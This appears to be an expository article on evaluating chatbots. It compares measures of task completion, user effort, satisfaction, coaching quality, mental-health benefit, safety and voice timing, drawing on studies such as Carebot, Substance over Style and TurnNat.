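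Companies often measure a chatbot's effectiveness by its escalation rate, the share of chats that go to an employee. But this rate doesn't distinguish customers who were helped from those who gave up. Suppose that out of 100 customers, the chatbot helps 60, passes 20 to an employee, and the other 20 give up. The escalation rate is 20%. If ten of the customers it passed on had given up instead, the rate would have been 10%. That would look like an improvement, even though the chatbot would have helped no one else.

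Evaluators should ask customers to rate their satisfaction with the return and with the chatbot separately. A customer may be pleased with the return but annoyed with the chatbot, and with only one question about the whole conversation, the chatbot would get credit for the employee's work.

In *Measure only what is measurable*, van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers usually assume a program can estimate satisfaction from the chat itself, without checking whether the chat contains enough evidence. They propose "conversation requirements" for each measure, like the system requirements for software. These would cover features such as message length, the number of turns, the range of topics and whether users type or press buttons. A chat conducted with buttons contains hardly any sign of how the user felt. If a chat doesn't meet the requirements for a measure, the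 evaluator should use a questionnaire.

The shoe chat shows why this is sensible. The customer writes only 22 words to the chatbot, too few for a reliable LIWC score. The customer ends with "Yes please", agreeing to talk to someone else because the chatbot has failed, although the words themselves sound content enough.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues outline research to establish the requirements but give no thresholds. One way to find them would be to collect satisfaction ratings for chats of many lengths, predict the ratings from the text, and see how many words the user must write before the predictions are accurate enough to use. They also suggest that chatbots could draw out more evidence, for example by saying "Have a good day!", which might get a warm reply, a curt one or none. But customers usually want to finish quickly, so a chatbot shouldn't prolong the conversation much just to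 make it easier to measure.

### Which measures should lead

Evaluations of chatbots that complete a task should put task completion first and, where possible, check it against evidence outside the conversation. Checking each request separately as well as the whole conversation is also useful. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 70% of the requests in *ToolTurns*, but a user with three requests had only a 40% chance of having all three completed.

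The next thing to measure is the user's effort, which includes time, turns, repairs, repeated requests and unanswered messages. Much of this is easy to get from logs. These counts are best compared between successful conversations, because a chat can also be short when the user has given up. Vocabulary range, readability and similarity between turns are mainly useful for finding out why a chatbot performs poorly, and none of the evidence here supports using them to decide whether it performs poorly.

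Bodhwani and colleagues recommend testing satisfaction and completion separately, since neither can replace the other. The navigation experiment with NAVI also found no clear link between the two. Ratings are most valuable for what a completion check misses, such as a justified refusal, a partial result, an unexpected solution, or a success that took thirty repairs. They can also show which of two equally successful versions people would rather use, but they are a poor way to find out which version succeeds more often. In *GAUGE*, even the judge that saw the agents' actions preferred the less successful agent in 31% of pairs whose success rates were within ten percentage points of each other.

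Some tasks have no result that a program can check. A recommender can suggest a film that exists and is available tonight, but only the user can judge, after watching it, whether it was a good choice.

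## Evaluating chatbots for conversation, support and coaching

Someone who talks to a chatbot to pass the time or after a bad day usually leaves no booking or database record for an evaluator to check. The experience is much of the purpose, so user ratings matter more than they do for a booking service. But people also use support and coaching chatbots to feel better or change their habits, and a rating at the end of a chat can't show whether they did.

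### What a free chat leaves out

Evaluators usually test open-domain chatbots by asking people to chat about whatever they like. In *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?*, Doğruöz and Skantze (2022) examined what kinds of talk this produces. They used a list of "speech events", or kinds of conversation, that two researchers compiled in 1996 from the diaries of 48 students. The list includes small talk, gossip, complaining, breaking bad news, making plans and asking a favour.

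Two annotators labelled 50 conversations between people and the chatbot Meena, and agreed that 44 were mainly small talk. So were 49 of 50 conversations between two people with much the same instructions, so Meena doesn't explain the result. Strangers with no shared history and no reason to talk have little to plan, complain about or apologize for. Small talk also requires little coherence, because people readily jump between topics and politely overlook an odd remark. A chatbot can therefore do well in a free chat without showing that it can keep to a purpose for ten turns.

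Doğruöz and Skantze then tried 16 kinds of talk with Blender, a Facebook chatbot from 2020. One tester held two conversations of each kind, one with Blender and one with a human partner, who did not know what kind of talk to expect. Five judges compared each pair of transcripts, believing that both partners were chatbots. They answered three questions on a scale from −3 (definitely Blender) to 3 (definitely the person). The table shows their average answers for some kinds of talk.

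| Kind of talk | More coherent | More human | Better for a long conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Breaking bad news | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Asking a favour | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Small talk | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Gossip | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Persuading | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 16 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The person did better in almost every comparison. When the tester was too busy to go shopping and asked Blender to do it as a favour, Blender offered to take the tester along to its favourite grocery store.

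In an earlier test by Blender's developers, judges preferred its open-ended chats to human ones about half the time. Doğruöz and Skantze suggest that Blender did so much worse in their study because they tested a wider range of talk. Their own figures do little to support this, because the person's lead over Blender in small talk was about the same as the average lead across all 16 kinds of talk. The difference may owe more to the tester, who was persistent and knew which partner was the chatbot, and to the cooperative human partner.

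Blender is also long outdated, and a current chatbot would handle the shopping request far better. But free chats have the same problem with any chatbot. To find out how a chatbot responds to bad news or a disagreement, an evaluator has to give the tester a reason to bring it up.

Users can also rate the coherence of each reply themselves. Grassi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa (2021), in *Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Flow Management for Social Robots and Conversational Agents*, had 100 people each exchange 20 messages with one of five partners, including the companion chatbot Replika and a person pretending to be a chatbot. They then rated every reply from 1 to 7. A reply counted as coherent if it fitted what the user had just written or what the chatbot had written earlier. The second condition matters when the user writes something like "I will think about that", which names no topic, because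 a good reply may then return to the earlier subject.

### A support chatbot that did better on paper

Garg, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers*, evaluated a support chatbot called Carebot with metrics, a model judge and expert reviewers, and then with users. Carebot is for people aged 18 to 25 who look after an ill or disabled relative, partner or friend. To build it, the team further trained Google's Gemma 3 on 10,000 conversations between a caregiver and a supportive companion. Another language model, GLM 5.2, invented these conversations, using transcripts from real caregivers as examples.

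The team first compared Carebot's replies with those of the original Gemma 3. On 500 invented messages, Carebot scored higher on three of five reference-based metrics, including ROUGE-L (0.195 vs. 0.157), and lower on the other two. For 54 passages from real interviews, GLM 5.2 judged each pair of replies twice, once in each order. It chose the same reply both times for 46 pairs, and in 39 of those (85%) it chose Carebot's. Human reviewers who did not know which model wrote each reply also clearly preferred Carebot's, which they found warmer and less formulaic, but they read only 15 examples from each model.

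Ninety young people, most of them university students in India, then chatted with one of the two models about topics of their own choice.

| Users' answers | Original model | Carebot |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating (1 to 10) | 7.44 | 7.38 |
| Tone (1 to 5) | 4.09 | 3.73 |
| Replies too practical | 13% | 49% |
| Replies too emotional | 47% | 22% |
| Balance about right | 40% | 29% |
| Replies too short or lacking depth | 20% | 40% |

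Only the difference in "too practical" remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Users gave the two models similar overall ratings but had nearly opposite complaints about them, which the overall ratings alone would not have shown. Garg and colleagues conclude that many Carebot users wanted to feel heard and got advice instead. That is plausible, but nearly half of the other model's users found its replies too emotional, so a warmer chatbot would not have pleased everyone.

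Garg and colleagues give four possible reasons why the earlier evaluation favoured Carebot and users did not:

- The metrics, judge and reviewers assessed single replies, while users experienced whole conversations.
- GLM 5.2 had written both the training conversations and the reference replies, and language models used as judges tend to prefer their own style.
- An observer may see empathy in a reply that does not comfort the person who receives it.
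- The test messages may have resembled Carebot's training data more than they resembled what users wrote.

Some evidence supports the second reason. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a judge with no part in the training data, preferred each model in 14 pairs. But its choice in the other 26 pairs depended on which reply came first, so the tie is weak evidence. GLM 5.2's bias toward its own style also can't explain why the human reviewers preferred Carebot, though the first and third reasons could. To separate those two, researchers could ask outside readers to rate the users' complete conversations. If they still preferred Carebot, the length of the material would not be the explanation. Garg and colleagues cannot run this test because they did not store the conversations.

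The earlier evaluation also did not measure the balance between comfort and advice, the only thing on which users clearly distinguished the models. The team had sensibly told the judges not to reward length for its own sake, but this may have hidden a brevity that some users disliked.

The user study also has weaknesses. The researchers assigned people to a model by time slot instead of at random. About seven in ten users of the original model reported caring for someone, compared with about half of Carebot's users, so many participants were not caregivers by their own account. Both models also had instructions to be practical and concise, which Carebot may have followed more closely. The study shows that a model that does well on metrics and with reviewers may not do well with users, but it is weak evidence about which model would suit caregivers better.

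### Coaching and three views of the same conversations

In coaching, the user often starts with only a vague goal, which the conversation is supposed to make clearer. In *Substance over Style* (Srinivas, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 31 people each talked to five versions of a health coach, for a total of 155 conversations. Participants picked a problem that mattered to them, such as poor sleep. All five versions ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model.

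The directive version gave advice freely. Two interrogative versions asked many questions before they recommended anything. Two facilitative versions also asked questions but made recommendations sooner and brought the conversation to a close. Each pair had a basic version and an expert version, which followed advice from professional coaches, such as exploring why the user wanted to reach a goal and offering encouragement.

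| Version | In users' top two overall | In top two for substance | In top two for style | Forced endings | Median words per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert facilitative | 61% | 66% | 44% | 16–19% | 71 |
| Basic facilitative | 58% | 52% | 57% | 16–19% | 65 |
| Directive | 42% | 44% | 45% | 26% | 44 |
| Basic interrogative | 35% | 32% | 39% | 58% | 35 |
| Expert interrogative | 3% | 7% | 14% | 71% | 41 |

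One passage of the paper switches the overall figures of the two interrogative versions, but its other results show that the expert version did worst. "Substance" includes understanding the user's purpose and giving relevant recommendations, and "style" includes tone, length and empathy. A forced ending is one where the conversation did not close naturally.

The most popular and least popular versions followed the same expert advice, so the advice alone did not make a good coach. Srinivas and colleagues conclude that users appreciate good style only when it comes with substance. The expert interrogative version had instructions to encourage people, yet only 13% of users put it in their top two for encouragement. This result fits their conclusion, but it could also be a halo effect, in which users tired of its questions marked it down for everything.

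Some simple counts did not reflect these preferences. For every version, the median number of turns was eight or nine, and users wrote about 14 or 15 words per turn. Reply length was more informative, since the two favourite versions wrote the longest replies. But the directive and expert interrogative versions wrote replies of similar length, even though users liked one far more than the other.

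Forced endings followed the overall ranking closely. In *GAUGE*, by contrast, almost all the failed conversations ended normally, possibly because it used simulated customers, who may be less likely than real people to lose patience.

After each conversation, users answered 19 questions about it. Three professional coaches and a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, later answered the same questions from the transcripts. The table shows how well the answers agreed, measured by intraclass correlations.

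| Subject of the questions | Coaches and users | Model judge and users | Coaches and model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Working relationship | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Support for motivation | 0.25 | 0.26 | −0.09 |
| Goal-setting | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

The coaches' ratings of usability and the working relationship were much closer to users' ratings than the model's were. Part of the coaches' advantage comes from averaging, because the study compared the mean of three coaches' scores with a single score from the model. The model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is also much less capable than current models.

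Srinivas and colleagues suggest that outside raters do best on goal-setting because it is more objective. The model judge's ratings fit this explanation, but the coaches agreed with users slightly more about usability than about goal-setting. On motivation, the coaches' and the model's ratings matched users' equally poorly and did not agree with each other at all, so there was no shared outside view that an evaluator could have used in place of the users' own.

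The study also examined how users' answers related to their satisfaction. Satisfied users tended to find the chatbot realistic and engaging, and to feel that it handled their feedback well and gave them confidence to change. Answers about setting specific, measurable goals were not significantly related to satisfaction. Users who felt that the chatbot had helped them explore their motivation were less satisfied, after the statistical model adjusted for their other answers. Srinivas and colleagues think this is because the unpopular expert interrogative version asked about motivation so much. A more general reason may be that being asked why you keep putting off exercise can be both irritating and useful.

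### Why a pleasing conversation may not help

*Evaluating Text-based Conversational Agents for Mental Health* (Gong, Wen and colleagues, 2025) shows how researchers usually assess benefit. The review covers 132 studies from a search that ended in June 2024. Of these, 126 used questionnaires or rating scales, 43 used interviews, and 33 used automatic evaluation, which ranged from word counts to BLEU and perplexity. Gong and colleagues describe the link between automatic scores and users' wellbeing as weak.

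Asking users is therefore normal in this field, but most of the studies were small and short. Of the 126 that used questionnaires or scales, 87 had fewer than 100 participants and only four had more than 1,000. Just 19 papers specified how long people used the chatbot, most often two to four weeks.

The questionnaires also differ in whether they assess the chatbot, such as its ease of use, or the user, such as their anxiety over the past two weeks. Of the 109 published scales in the review, 45 specify a time period. Scales without one may measure little more than a brief lift in mood after a friendly chat.

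A better conversation can improve one kind of result without clearly improving the other. *Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health* (Qin, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined 25 experiments with 4,525 participants. Each experiment varied a health chatbot's conversational skill, for example by adding empathy, humour or small talk. The table gives the average effects as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations.

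| Outcome | Effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Users' opinion of the chatbot | 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.66 |
| Psychological outcomes | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |
| Use of the chatbot | 0.11 | −0.05 to 0.26 |
| Health outcomes | 0.18 | −0.13 to 0.50 |

Better conversation made people think more highly of the chatbot and helped them psychologically, for example by making them feel understood. It had no clear effect on how much they used the chatbot or on health outcomes such as pain. Few of the experiments measured health, so the true effect on health could be zero or as large as the effect on opinions. Conversational skill may well improve people's health, but evaluators can't tell whether it does from users' opinions alone.

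To find out whether a chatbot improves wellbeing or changes behaviour, researchers need to take measurements before people use it and again weeks later, then compare the change with that of a similar group who didn't use it. The comparison matters because people often look for help when they feel at their worst, and many would have felt better a month later anyway.

Ratings are an even poorer guide to safety. One participant in the caregiver study reported that the original model had responded to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts with helplines for the United States and Canada. Garg and colleagues could not confirm this because they had no stored conversation. But a reply like that could be fluent, coherent and warm, and their evaluation did not test whether a helpline was in the right country.

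Dangerous replies may also be too rare for an ordinary user study to detect. If a chatbot gives one in every 1,000 conversations, a study of 100 conversations has about a 90% chance of containing none. Even if one did occur, a single very low rating would hardly change the average. Evaluators therefore have to test for such replies by sending the chatbot messages about self-harm, abuse and medical emergencies and having clinicians check the answers.

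People may also give high ratings to a chatbot that is bad for them. Garg and colleagues cite an analysis of posts by Replika users, some of whom had become emotionally dependent on the chatbot in a way that harmed their mental health. Users this dependent on a chatbot are unlikely to rate it badly.

### Voice chatbots

A plain transcript of a spoken conversation leaves out its timing. In *TurnNat*, Zhang, Thebaud and colleagues (2026) had listeners compare short recordings of natural conversations with altered copies. Listeners judged the original more natural 76% of the time when the altered reply came 1.2 to 2 seconds later, and 68% of the time when it came too early and overlapped the other speaker, though the early replies also sounded more artificially edited. Both versions had the same words, so a measure based only on words would have scored them equally.

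Faster replies are not always more natural. In *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) found that people responded within a second in 78% of cases where the speaker wanted an immediate answer, but in only 12% of cases that called for reflection. The spoken chatbot Moshi responded within a second at least 95% of the time. *SPEARBench* (2026) likewise reports that a system can answer quickly and rarely interrupt, yet still have unnatural timing.

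Shamsaie and Modarressi therefore designed a score that takes the speaker's intention into account. Across 88 combinations of system and condition, it had a rank correlation of 0.81 with human judgements, compared with 0.39 for the delay alone. However, people have to label the speakers' intentions, so the score still depends on human judgement.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* points out that timing problems such as silences and interruptions may lead callers to repeat a request or hang up. An evaluator who sees these reactions only in a transcript could easily blame the chatbot's wording.

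### Choosing an evaluation

For an open-domain chatbot, the user's own rating should come first, but testers need different reasons to talk, such as sharing bad news or planning a weekend. Labels for specific behaviours, like those in ABC-Eval, can then show why people disliked a conversation.

For a support chatbot, evaluators should ask people beforehand whether they want advice or someone to listen, and afterwards whether they got it. Those answers would have made the caregiver results much easier to interpret. Evaluators should also report users' experience, changes in their wellbeing and the safety of the replies separately, because a high average rating for warmth doesn't make up for a dangerous answer.

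Coaching comes closer to having a task outcome. If someone wanted to exercise three times a week, an evaluator can ask two months later whether they do. Many other things affect whether they do, so the evaluation also needs a comparison group. Professional coaches can check whether the advice was sound, which users may not be able to judge. Users are still the best source on whether the chatbot understood them and whether they would come back. For voice versions of any of these chatbots, raters should hear the recording.

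Linguistic measures are most useful here for monitoring a chatbot between user studies. If replies become twice as long after an update, or more people leave in the middle of a conversation, someone should read a sample of the conversations to find out why.
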